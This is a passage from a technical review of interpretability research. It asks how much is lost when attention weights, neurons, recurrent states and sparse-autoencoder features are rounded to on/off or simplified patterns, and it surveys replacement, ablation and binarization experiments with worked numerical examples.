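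A list of the most-attended items also doesn't show whether each item counted for or against the prediction. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the most-attended item and in many cases the model became more confident, so the item had been counting against the prediction. Raw attention weights did worst of the nine explanation methods they compared. Omitting this information is a problem when a reader is shown highlighted text, but it matters less when the simplified pattern runs inside the model, because the value vectors still determine whether an item counts for or against each answer.

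### Hard excerpts cut from soft attention

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, tested whether the top-scoring words are sufficient for classification. They trained a BERT classifier and scored each word by the attention it received from BERT's classification token in the second-to-last layer. They then extracted either the highest-scoring words or the contiguous span with the highest total score, and trained a second classifier on only these excerpts. The table gives the second classifier's F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

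| Task | Text kept | Full text | Top words | Top span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Results of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Each excerpt is a faithful account of what the second classifier used, since that classifier saw nothing else. But the second classifier is a different model, trained to work from excerpts. The scores therefore measure how much information about the task remains in the excerpts, not how the first classifier would behave if its own attention were binarized.

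Attention weights can also contribute little to a high score. Jain and colleagues asked people to label film reviews from excerpts alone. They correctly labeled 92% of the reviews from the method's best contiguous excerpts and 84% from random spans. Any test of a simplified pattern needs a similar comparison with a random baseline.

### Python programs as attention patterns

Hayes and colleagues put simplified attention patterns back into the original model. They recorded the attention weights of all 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B on a collection of simple stories. For each head, they gave another language model a summary of the largest 2.5% of the weights and asked it for a Python function that takes a text and returns a full table of attention weights. That model revised each program once, after seeing where the program fitted best and worst.

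A summary that keeps only the largest 2.5% of attention weights suits heads with a few strong links. In a text of 100 tokens, a head that attends only to the current and earlier tokens has 5,050 weights, so the summary keeps 126, little more than one per token. If the head spreads its attention evenly, its largest weights belong to the earliest tokens, because they have fewer tokens to attend to. The top 126 weights would then describe the attention of only about the first 16 tokens.

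The programs are not strictly binary. The weights for each token must add up to 1, but a program may return 0.7 and 0.3, and the instructions list mixed patterns as a possibility. The experiment therefore measures how much is lost when a simple rule replaces an attention pattern, and rounding accounts for at most part of what is lost. The experiment also replaces only the attention weights, which determine where a head reads, and leaves the value vectors, which determine what the head copies, unchanged.

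Hayes and colleagues measure fit by intersection over union (IoU). For each pair of positions, they take the smaller of the real and predicted weights and the larger of the two, and they divide the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones. Because each token's weights add up to 1, this can be rewritten as

IoU = (1 − d) / (1 + d)

where d is the average share of weight that the program puts in the wrong place, the same total variation distance as in the theory of top-k attention. An IoU of 0.5 means that a third of the weight is misplaced.

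The program kept for each head was the one that fitted best in the whole library, even if the language model had written it for another head. The averages in the paper's main text are higher than those in its appendix.

| Model | Heads | Program written for the head | Best program (main text) | Best program (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
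| Llama-3B | 672 | – | 0.79 | – |

According to the appendix figures, the best program for each TinyLlama head misplaces at least 20% of the attention weight on average, and the program written for that head misplaces at least 56%. For 99.9% of TinyLlama's heads, the best program was written for a different head. A few general rules apparently fit many heads, and the language model rarely found the best rule from one head's weights. The fits were worst for BERT, whose heads can attend to tokens in both directions.

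Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in order of fit, starting with the best. With a quarter of the heads replaced, they report that perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average across the three models that generate text. This means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 14%. The test used the same kind of stories that the programs were written for.

They also ran six multiple-choice tests of science knowledge and everyday reasoning. Replacing 30–40% of the heads did not significantly lower accuracy, and they say this holds for all four models. They conclude that programs can almost completely capture the role of up to 30–40% of heads. That conclusion is too strong, because deleting many of these heads works as well as replacing them.

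### Deleting the same heads

Removing a single attention head usually has little effect on a language model. According to *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (2023), for 95% of the heads in GPT-2, removing the head changes perplexity by less than 0.1 bit, though removing one particular head in the first layer raises it from 5.47 to 7.27. Almost any replacement for a typical head will therefore look harmless, so a program that replaces a head should count as successful only if it does better than removing the head.

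Hayes and colleagues compared replacing heads with programs to deleting them, which they did by setting the output of the same heads to zero in the same order. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, programs raised perplexity less than deletion did at every level they tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads (some 176) had been replaced or deleted.

They attribute this to attention sinks, which make up most of the first heads replaced. These heads put most of their weight on the first token and contribute little. Suppose a head gives weight 0.95 to a first token with a value of 0.1, and weight 0.05 to a word with a value of 5. The head outputs about 0.35, a program that attends only to the first token outputs 0.1, and deletion gives 0. Both replacements are close to the original, although the program describes the attention pattern almost perfectly and deletion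 doesn't describe it at all. The small effect of replacing the first quarter of TinyLlama's heads is therefore weak evidence that the programs capture anything the model uses.

It is still some evidence that the pattern matters, because sinks can be deleted but can't be pointed at arbitrary words without harming the model. A program that made the head in this example read the word instead would output 5. Hayes and colleagues tested this kind of error by giving each head a random program from the wrong category, and perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced. With a quarter of the heads replaced this way, Llama-3B scored 26% on four-option science questions, about as well as guessing.

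On the multiple-choice tests, replacing heads with programs gave nearly the same accuracy as deleting them, until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's had been replaced or deleted. For GPT-2, this covers the whole 30–40% range. Each test had only 200 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and small losses would go unnoticed. Word prediction can be more sensitive. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) reports that replacing the attention patterns of pretrained models with constant ones hurt the prediction of masked words more than other language tasks.

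The best evidence for the programs is thus that they give lower perplexity than zero ablation in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. But zero ablation is a weak baseline, because it can put the model in an unusual state. A constant attention pattern, averaged over many texts, would be a stronger one. If it did as well as the program, the program's rules about particular words would add nothing. Another useful test would keep only the largest few of each head's own weights and rescale them, to show how much of the damage comes from dropping small weights and how much from errors in the program.

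### Argmax in pretrained models

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) came closest to testing argmax itself in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*. They multiplied every parameter of four pretrained models by 1,000. This multiplies attention scores by at least a million, so almost all of a head's attention weight goes to the highest-scoring position, or is split equally if several positions tie. They call the result a saturated network.

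They ran the original and discrete versions of each model on 100 sentences and compared the internal vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. In the last layer, the similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet. RoBERTa's similarity was 0.94 in the second-to-last layer but 0.65 in the last, and BERT's similarities were lower. The similarity was about 0 in untrained versions of the models other than T5, so training had moved those models towards their discrete versions.

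A cosine similarity of 0.9 still allows large errors, since the distance between two vectors of equal length is then 45% of that length. The comparison also doesn't isolate attention, because the multiplication affects every layer. It measures internal vectors rather than predictions.

Merrill and colleagues also trained small language models, which reached a similarity of 1.00. Most heads in the saturated versions attended either to about one position or to about 41, the average number available. Saturation preserves the second group only because tied positions share the weight. Strict argmax must pick one position, so these heads could no longer average over many. Suppose a head compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets by averaging +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. With six opening and four closing brackets it outputs 0.2, but with argmax it would output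 +1 or −1.

### Top-k attention on long texts

Top-k attention keeps more positions and leaves their weights graded, so all of its loss comes from pruning. Engineers study it mainly to save memory. In *Memory-efficient Transformers via Top-k Attention*, Gupta, Dar and colleagues (2021) present it as a replacement that needs no retraining, but they tested it without retraining on the MLP layers of a question-answering model. For attention layers, they trained new models with top-k in place.

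The share of attention weight on the top positions gives an idea of how well attention heads would work if their weights were replaced with binary ones. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) reports this share for retrieval heads, which look up information from earlier in a text.

| Positions kept, out of 35,483 | Attention weight kept |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 64.2% |
| 4,096 | 77.6% |
| 8,504 (as many as needed for 90%) | 90.0% |
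| 16,384 | 93.8% |

The number of positions needed to cover most of a head's attention weight depends heavily on the prompt. In a test that required finding a planted fact in a long text, two tokens held 96.6% of a retrieval head's weight. At the word "Galápagos" in a long passage, the same head spread its weight over many related words, and reaching 90% took about 8,000 tokens. "Copies from the best match" could describe the head well on the first prompt and poorly on the second. A single verdict on whether a head tolerates rounding can therefore mislead, even if it is accurate on average.

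The loss also depends on the layer and the task. In *Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing* (2025), the top 256 of 100,000 positions cover most of the weight in most heads, excluding the first token and the most recent ones, which the method always keeps. But heads in the first layer spread their weight so evenly that the method gives them full attention. *PeekKV* (2026) reports that compressing all heads except retrieval heads barely changes the output on tasks that depend on recall, but on other tasks the compressed heads can be among the most important.

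An attention head that works with a simple pattern may still not work with a discrete one. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) describes models in which a quarter of the heads switch, during pretraining, to fixed patterns that ignore the text. This raised perplexity by only about 0.2%. The heads best suited to fixed patterns had diffuse attention, with 19% of their weight on the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41% for the others. A fixed table of weights can describe such a head well, but argmax would discard most of its attention weight. The models could adapt during training, so the small increase in perplexity is weak evidence about the effect of replacing heads afterwards.

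Heads that attend to one fixed place should be the safest to round, since rounding discards little of their weight. First-token heads are an example, and first-token programs are the most common good fits in GPT-2. But many of these heads are attention sinks, so the evidence that rounding is harmless comes mostly from the heads that matter least. Previous-token heads would be a better test. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes them as necessary for known circuits in GPT-2, where they pass information about each token to the next position. Replacing their weights with a strict "previous token" rule, and deleting the heads for comparison, would show whether rounding is also harmless in heads that matter to the model's behavior.

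### Clean patterns that have no effect

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, object that an attention pattern can look meaningful and have nothing to do with the output. They prove that setting a transformer's output weights to zero makes it output zero on every input, whatever its query and key weights are. Attention patterns alone therefore cannot determine what a model does.

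Attention patterns in trained models can also suggest the wrong computation. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy strings of balanced brackets (Dyck strings), and it reached over 96% accuracy. One layer attended to particular types of bracket, the next attended to closing brackets, and the last avoided one type. Someone looking at these patterns might conclude that the model was matching brackets. None of these patterns helps with copying, which the model can do by passing each token through the residual stream.

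A model can also depend on an attention pattern that looks meaningless. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with perfectly even attention can predict the next closing bracket in strings of any length, even though the answer depends only on the last unmatched opening bracket. This works because the two brackets of a matched pair make opposite contributions. In "[()", the round brackets cancel and only the square one is left. In practice, models with their attention fixed to be even got over 99% right. Argmax would keep only one bracket, so the contributions could no longer cancel.

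Ordinary training doesn't consistently produce one attention pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models from 40 random starting points and compared their attention on the same string. The average squared difference between two models' attention patterns was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 between random patterns, even though the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy.

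Replacement tests answer part of this objection, because they measure how a pattern affects the output. But used alone, they would give a misleading explanation a perfect score if the copying model ignores the head, since replacing its weights with "attend to closing brackets" would change nothing. Testing deletion and wrong patterns as well would expose the problem, because those wouldn't change the output either. With even attention, the same tests would support the right explanation, because an even pattern would preserve the predictions, while deletion or argmax would damage them.

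The result also depends on whether the other heads are allowed to adapt. Wen and colleagues contrast two earlier findings. When researchers disabled single heads without changing the rest, the most important heads tended not to have interpretable patterns. When others retrained a model while pruning its heads, most of the remaining heads had recognizable roles, such as tracking position or syntax. Wen and colleagues consider retraining the more practical test of importance, but they note that the remaining heads may no longer correspond to the original ones. The test without retraining is therefore the relevant one for explaining an existing model.

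## Step-function tests on neurons and sparse features

Explanations usually describe the neurons and features in a circuit as on or off. Researchers can test this description directly by inserting a step function into the trained model, so that each unit outputs one of two values, and comparing the model's behaviour before and after. Many studies instead binarize the units and train a new classifier on the result, which doesn't test whether the original model would behave the same way.

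### Binarized responses in image networks

The practice goes back to early deep image networks. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, studied a version of AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs. They set every response above zero in one layer to 1 and left the rest at 0. They trained a linear classifier on these values to recognize 20 kinds of object. The table gives mean average precision, which is 100 when the classifier ranks every image with the object above every image without it.

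| Layer | Responses above zero | Graded responses | On/off responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv-1 | 87.5% | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| conv-2 | 44.5% | 45.3 | 43.0 |
| conv-3 | 31.8% | 50.7 | 47.2 |
| conv-4 | 32.0% | 54.5 | 51.5 |
| conv-5 | 27.7% | 65.6 | 60.8 |
| fc-6 | 16.1% | 71.7 | 71.5 |
| fc-7 | 21.6% | 74.1 | 73.7 |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that magnitude is largely unimportant. That fits the two fully connected layers near the output (fc-6 and fc-7), but binarizing the convolutional layers lowers the score by 2.3 to 7.4 points. In a separate test, they discarded location by keeping only each filter's largest response anywhere in the image. In conv-5 this lowered the score by 3.1 points, compared with 4.8 for binarizing. But when the task was to find where an object is, discarding location lowered the conv-5 score from 47.6 to 25.4, while binarizing lowered it only to 45.7.

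Most first-layer units are on most of the time, so zero may be a poor threshold for them, but this can't fully explain the layer's large loss. Units in fc-6 are off almost as often as first-layer units are on, and fc-6 loses almost nothing.

These tests use a new classifier, as did the earlier tests on text excerpts, so the results show that information about the object survives binarization, not that the original network could use it. Suppose a unit has strength 1 on bicycles and 5 on cars, and the network answers "car" when the strength exceeds 3. If binarization sets the unit to 1 whenever it is on, the network never answers "car". A new classifier can still recover the accuracy by relying on another unit that is on only for cars and that the original network ignored at this step.

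Wu, Lin and Tang (2015), in *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, binarized ordinary trained networks and measured accuracy both with the original classifier and after retraining. When they binarized all layers, they retrained after each one.

| Data and layers binarized | Graded | On/off, original classifier | On/off, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, last layer | 99.11% | 95.38% | 98.37% |
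| CIFAR-10 photographs, last layer | 75.40% | 38.04% | 62.39% |
| ImageNet photographs, last layer | 56.66% | 53.67% | 54.06% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, all layers | 75.40% | 18.15% | 45.48% |

Binarizing the last layer on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 37 points. Retraining the classifier on the on/off values recovered 24 of those points but not the other 13, so about two thirds of the loss came from a mismatch between the on/off values and the original classifier. Someone who saw only the retrained score would greatly overestimate how well the on/off version predicts the original network. With the original classifier, the on/off version and the original network can agree on at most 63% of images (the 38% that the on/off version gets right plus the 25% that the original network gets wrong).

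On ImageNet, the original classifier lost only 3 points, so on/off values in a single late layer can be nearly enough without retraining. When every layer was binarized without retraining, errors built up and ImageNet accuracy fell from 55.10% to 0.1%, equivalent to random guessing among 1,000 classes. Part of this drop may come from a poor choice of "on" value, because the test does not fit that value to the weights that follow.

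Classification also tolerates some error, since the right class only has to score higher than the others. In *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026), sparse codes trained to be binary lost less than 0.4 points of classification accuracy. But when the task was to predict a number, binarizing worsened the results for every type of unit.

### Two fitted levels per node

The most direct test on language models is in an appendix by Gao and colleagues. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving about 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double closing quote, they pruned the model to a small circuit. They then inserted the two-level step function described earlier at every node of the circuit and measured the task loss.

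To find starting values for a node's low level ℓ and high level r, the algorithm tries cut-offs a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between the node's smallest and largest activations. For each cut-off, ℓ is the mean of the activations below it and r is the mean of those above. The algorithm keeps the pair that harms performance least.

Suppose a node's activations are 0, 1, 2.5 and 8, so the three cut-offs are 2, 4 and 6. The first cut-off gives levels of 0.5 and 5.25, and the other two both give 1.17 and 8. The final step function switches at the midpoint between the levels, not at the cut-off. For the first cut-off, the midpoint is 2.88, so the activation of 2.5 counts as "off" even though it helped to set the "on" level.

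The step is introduced gradually. Each node outputs a mixture of its real activation and a smooth curve between the two levels, controlled by a temperature

t = (1 − p)⁵

where p is the share of training completed. At t = 1 the node is unchanged, and at t = 0 it is a pure step function. The temperature is 0.33 after a fifth of the training and 0.03 halfway through, so the levels spend most of the training close to their final, discrete use.

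This design isolates rounding loss unusually well. Gao and colleagues had already pruned every circuit to a task loss of 0.15, so any later increase comes from binarizing. They report that they can often binarize a task's circuit, but the results are very noisy. They plot the loss averaged over all tasks, which can hide complete failures on individual tasks. If 15 of the 20 tasks stayed at 0.15 and the other five rose to 0.69, the loss from guessing between two answers, the average would be only 0.29.

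The loss after binarizing depends on two aspects of model size.

| Change to the model | Size of circuits | Loss after binarizing |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters in total, same number of nonzero weights | Smaller | Tends to fall |
| More nonzero weights, same total | Larger | Tends to fall |

Small circuits and binary units are therefore partly competing goals, because reducing the number of nonzero weights gives a shorter diagram but makes its units harder to describe as on or off. The number of connections per neuron can't explain the pattern, since it falls with the first change and rises with the second. Capacity may explain it, since both changes make the model better at predicting code. A model with more capacity may be able to give each distinction its own unit, such as one for "inside a list" and one for "inside a nested list", while a model with less has to encode both as different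 strengths of one unit. Gao and colleagues do not test this.

Because the levels are chosen to give good performance, the test is more lenient than it looks. A high level above the node's usual "on" value can make up for a signal that binarizing weakened elsewhere, or make the circuit more confident in its answers. A low loss therefore shows that some pair of levels per node is enough for the task, but variation in the model's own activations may still have an effect. The interchange test checks for this more strictly, and Gao and colleagues say that their circuits pass it on some tasks but not all. Fitting the levels is still far more limited than training a new classifier, since it adds only two numbers per node.

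Some nodes are easy to understand but hard to binarize. Certain attention keys grow steadily through the text, which makes a head attend more to recent tokens. If each token's score is 1 higher than the previous token's, the latest token gets 63% of the attention weight. Suppose a step function gives the keys of the first 50 of 100 tokens one value and those of the last 50 another. The last 50 tokens then have equal scores, so none can get more than 2%. The head would still favour the second half of the text but could no longer pick out the latest token.

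### A circuit that counts by averaging

The bracket-counting circuit shows what such a graded signal can do. The model has to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and with two if it is nested. According to Gao and colleagues, who traced the circuit by hand, it works in three steps:

1. Each opening bracket activates a "bracket detector" at its own position.
2. An attention head in layer 2 spreads its attention almost evenly over the text, so its output is the average of the detector over all tokens. This average is the model's estimate of nesting depth.
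3. A head in layer 4 compares the estimate with a fixed score, called a sink, that competes for its attention. If the estimate is high enough, the head attends to the text and produces a signal for a double bracket. Otherwise the sink takes nearly all of the attention, and the model closes the list with a single bracket.

An average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets:

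depth signal = opening brackets / tokens

Suppose the second head can attend only to the sink, which has a score of 7, and one other token, whose score is 100 times the depth signal. The attention weight on that token is then 1 / (1 + exp(7 − token score)).

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Depth signal | Attention weight | Model closes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 12% | ] |
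| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 95% | ]] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 12% | ] (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray "[" | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 95% | ]] (wrong) |

The long nested list produces exactly the same signal as the short flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them in the full model. On long lists, the model's preference for the double bracket weakened as the depth signal did, an effect they call "context dilution". Longer lists also caused errors in ordinary dense models of similar ability, so the weakness is not limited to models with few nonzero weights.

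An on/off label for the depth signal, such as "on inside nested lists", would predict neither error, because both come from how the model computes the signal, which the label leaves out. The label would still score high in a test on short lists without stray brackets, where it is accurate.

Running the circuit with a step function on the depth signal would predict the model's behavior better than the label, because the averaging happens before the step. The step function switches at 0.075, halfway between the levels of 0.05 and 0.10. On the long nested list, the average is 0.05, so the binarized circuit makes the same mistake as the model. However, it would fail more abruptly than the model as lists get longer. When a nested list grows from 24 to 28 tokens, the attention weight falls from 79% to 54% in the original circuit, but from 95% to 12% in the binarized one.

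The best explanation of this unit is a fraction, which takes one line to state and predicts the errors on inputs outside the task. A graded quantity can be as easy to explain as a binary one if its magnitude follows a simple rule.

### Labels based on the strongest activations

Researchers usually have no such rule for a neuron's magnitude. They look at the inputs that activate the neuron most and label it with whatever those inputs have in common. Agrawal and colleagues objected in 2014 that even if the ten images that most activate a filter all show cats, we still don't know how it responds to other images of cats.

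They therefore tested filters at every cut-off. At each one, they measured the share of images above it that showed a given kind of object (precision) and the share of all images of that object that were above it (recall). For most kinds of object, even the best filters lost much of their precision once the cut-off was low enough to include a modest share of the object's images. The exceptions included bicycles, people, cars and cats. Most filters therefore had a clear meaning only near the top of their range, if at all.

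A made-up neuron shows how much a label can miss. Suppose it responds to 500 image patches, 75 of which show cars.

| Activation | Patches | Patches with cars | Share of the neuron's total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| About 4 | 90 | 45 | 43% |
| About 1 | 400 | 20 | 48% |

The neuron's ten strongest activations are all on patches that show cars, but those patches account for only a tenth of the total signal it sends to later layers. The label "car detector" has to be tested together with a threshold, because an explanation that counts the neuron as "on" only at 8 leaves out the other 90% of the signal, and one that counts it as "on" whenever it is above zero is wrong about 85% of the patches.

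Automatic labelling methods face the same problem. Network Dissection, as *Summit* (2019) describes it, measures how well a filter's activations align with a concept. Such a method needs a cut-off to compare graded activations with a concept that is either present or absent. Compositional Explanations extends the idea to logical formulas, such as "wheel and not bicycle". In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) criticize Compositional Explanations for checking its formulas only against the highest activations. They instead group a neuron's activations into several ranges and look for formulas for each, so the explanation has several levels per neuron instead of two. For the neuron above, this might give "car" for the top range and "car or boat" for the middle one.

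Sparse autoencoders still have the problem, so Quirke and colleagues trained autoencoders with binary features instead. Human ratings may not reveal the problem. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) asked raters whether they could explain a feature's behaviour, particularly on the examples that activated it most. A feature can pass this test even if nobody can explain its weak activations.

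Predicting activations from an explanation is a better test of the whole activation range. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) used Claude 3 Opus to write an explanation of each feature and then predict its activations on new text from that explanation. Random SAE features scored significantly higher than random neurons. This shows that features are easier to explain than neurons on average, but a single score per feature doesn't separate errors about whether the feature is active from errors about how strongly.

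### Separating "whether" from "how much"

The gated sparse autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes these two things separately. An ordinary SAE uses one number per feature for both, and its training penalizes the sum of all feature strengths so that few features are active. The penalty also makes active features too weak. For a single feature with true strength x, training minimizes

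(x − f)² + λ·f

which gives f = x − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, true strengths of 6 and 2 become 5 and 1. The feature is still on in both cases, but both strengths are too low, and the ratio between them has changed from 3 to 5. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this effect shrinkage.

In a gated SAE, the strength of a feature is a product:

f = step(gate score) × max(0, magnitude score)

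The gate score determines whether the feature is on, and the magnitude score determines how strong it is. The penalty applies only to the gate score. Both scores measure the activation along the same direction, with a different scale and offset, so the unit is equivalent to a threshold θ on one number. With θ = 2, magnitude scores of 1.5, 2.5 and 7 become 0, 2.5 and 7, so the gate removes weak activations but keeps the differences among strong ones. If a single "on" value replaced both 2.5 and 7, the best choice would be 4.75, which is off by 2.25 in each case.

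Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how much of the improvement of gated SAEs over ordinary ones comes from better magnitudes. They took ordinary SAEs for a one-layer language model, kept the feature directions fixed, and trained only a new scale and offset for each feature's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the performance gap. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from learning better feature directions.

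The experiment compares magnitudes that are systematically too low with corrected ones. Both versions still distinguish a weak activation from a strong one, so the result is not evidence that magnitudes don't matter. A test of an on/off account would keep the gate and replace the magnitude score with one constant per feature. The rounding loss would then be the increase in the language model's loss compared with the ordinary gated SAE.

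### Predicting a label from binarized features

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, binarized the features of existing SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They used the features to detect harmful prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safety training (jailbreaks), and toxic text in several languages. For each text, they summed each feature's strength over all tokens and set the feature to 1 if the total exceeded 1, and to 0 otherwise. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the text's label from these values.

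The binarized features outperformed both word counts and a classifier trained on the model's own activations. When Gallifant and colleagues kept only the strongest 20 or 50 features on each token, binarizing sometimes lowered the score. With all features included, the binarized version matched the best score of the selections that kept graded values. Perhaps thousands of on/off values carry enough overlapping information to make up for the missing magnitudes, much as in the image networks.

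A feature can also fire and still count as off, because the threshold applies to the sum of its strengths across tokens. A feature with strength 0.3 on each of four tokens has a sum of 1.2 and counts as on, while one with strength 0.9 on a single token counts as off. More features pass the threshold in long texts than in short ones. The binarized value therefore depends on both how strongly a feature fires and how many tokens it fires on, although Gallifant and colleagues describe it as showing whether the feature was triggered at all.

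The more basic limitation is that the classifier predicts labels, not the language model's behavior. A feature can help detect toxic text even if Gemma doesn't use it when writing a reply. The binarized values are never put back into the model, so the experiment can't show how Gemma would behave with on/off features.

One of their experiments does try to predict a model's behaviour. A classifier used binarized features of the question and its accompanying text to predict whether the largest model would answer correctly, and reached an F1 score above 80% when the question came with the right text. But features from a much smaller Gemma model predicted the large model's success nearly as well as the large model's own features, and sometimes better. The classifier must be able to rely on something both models represent, such as the question's difficulty, so it can predict when the large model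 will be right without reproducing how that model finds the answer.

### Putting on/off features back into the model

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did put on/off features back into a model. They used GPT-2 Small and the John-and-Mary task. Three facts define each prompt: the name to predict, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. They approximated the activation at each point in the known circuit as

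average activation + u(name to predict) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

Each u is a fixed vector, the average activation over prompts with that name or order minus the overall average. A feature such as "the name to predict is Mary" is either present at full strength or absent. Unlike the levels of Gao and colleagues, these vectors are computed from the model's average activations and not fitted to performance.

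Makelov and colleagues replaced the activations of whole groups of attention heads with these sums and found them sufficient for the task, as measured by the average logit difference. They tested a single change in a second model, which had four layers and was trained on simple stories. Each prompt describes a child who loves one kind of animal and one sport, and ends with "both". When they copied in the real activation from a prompt with a different animal, the new animal had the highest logit of the six animals compared on 77.1% of prompts. When they instead subtracted the old animal's fixed vector and added the new one's, the figure was 73%. Guessing would give 17%, so the fixed vectors reproduced most of the effect.

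This is the best evidence that on/off features can be enough in a model that was not trained to be binary. But the cases are favourable, because a name either is or isn't "Mary". Makelov and colleagues chose fixed strengths because they expected the features in this task to be either on or off. The sums also omit every other difference between prompts, so any loss combines the effects of pruning and rounding. The average logit difference can also hide errors that cancel.

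Magnitude also affects which features an SAE finds. In one attention head of GPT-2, the activations encode both the name to predict and the repeated name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The vectors for the name to predict are slightly longer. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with many settings and counted the names that some feature matched reasonably well (an F1 score of at least 0.5). At the best setting, 85% of the names to predict had a matching feature, but only 10% of the repeated names did. When they shortened the longer vectors, the SAEs found more of the repeated names.

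Their F1 score depends only on whether a feature is on or off, not on how strong it is. Suppose a feature has strength 6 on the 10 prompts about Mary and 0.2 on 90 others. It counts as on for all 100, so its precision is 10% and its F1 score is 0.18. With a threshold of 3, it would detect Mary perfectly. Some of the missing names may therefore have features that a higher threshold would reveal.

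## Extraction of finite-state machines from gates and recurrent states

In a recurrent network, rounding error at one step carries over into the next. If a gate stays at 0.9 for 20 steps, about 12% (0.9²⁰) of a stored value is left, but rounding the gate to 1 keeps all of it.

Rounding the state instead of the gate can cause the opposite failure. With the same gate, a state that starts at 0 and keeps receiving a candidate value of 1 goes to 0.1, then 0.19, and passes 0.5 after seven steps. If an explanation rounds the state to 0 or 1 after every step, 0.1 becomes 0 each time and the state never changes. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) describes this kind of freezing in compressed language models. The standard remedy is to store each rounding error and add it back before the next rounding, but an explanation that did this would have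 a graded state again.

Errors in a recurrent state fade at the same rate as the information it stores. If every step adds the same error e and the gate has value g, the total error approaches e/(1 − g), which is 10e for a gate of 0.9 and 100e for a gate of 0.99. If the errors are random and independent, with typical size e, their typical total is e/√(1 − g²), or 2.3e and 7.1e for the same gates. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) derives the general formula, which accounts for how errors from different steps can reinforce or cancel each other under ordinary rounding.

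Even fine rounding can change a model's behaviour. According to *Low-Discrepancy Dither for Quantized Recurrent State Caches* (2026), NVIDIA found that storing the recurrent state of its Nemotron 3 Super model in a 16-bit format made the model's outputs up to 37% longer. A state with two levels per unit is far coarser, so it can work over many steps only if the network itself corrects small errors.

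### From a continuous state to a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. For example, a machine that accepts strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row needs four states. Three of them track whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth is for strings that have already failed.

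In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) extract finite-state machines by dividing each neuron's range from 0 to 1 into q equal intervals. With q = 2 this binarizes every neuron, and N neurons give 2ᴺ regions. The algorithm starts from the network's initial state and tries every input symbol. Each new region it reaches becomes a state of the machine, represented by the first activation vector found in that region. When the algorithm finds no new regions, a standard procedure merges states that behave identically. Omlin and Giles increase q until the machine classifies every training string correctly.

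Twenty-five networks, each with eight neurons, were trained on 1,000 strings from a language defined by a ten-state machine. The table shows how often the networks and the machines extracted from them misclassified new strings.

| Test strings | Network | Machine with the smallest q | Machines with larger q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1–15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| Length 100 | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
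| Length 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

The coarsest machine is almost perfect at the task, which makes it less faithful to the network. The two must disagree on at least 4.57% of the longest strings. When the networks were trained on only 300 strings, they erred on 25.89% of the longest strings and the machines on 12.39%, a disagreement of at least 13.5%. Rounding removed errors that the networks make. The machines with larger q erred about as often as the networks on the longest strings, so they may have been more faithful, but their errors may have been on different strings. Omlin and Giles wanted the best model of the language and didn't measure agreement.

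### Queries and counterexamples

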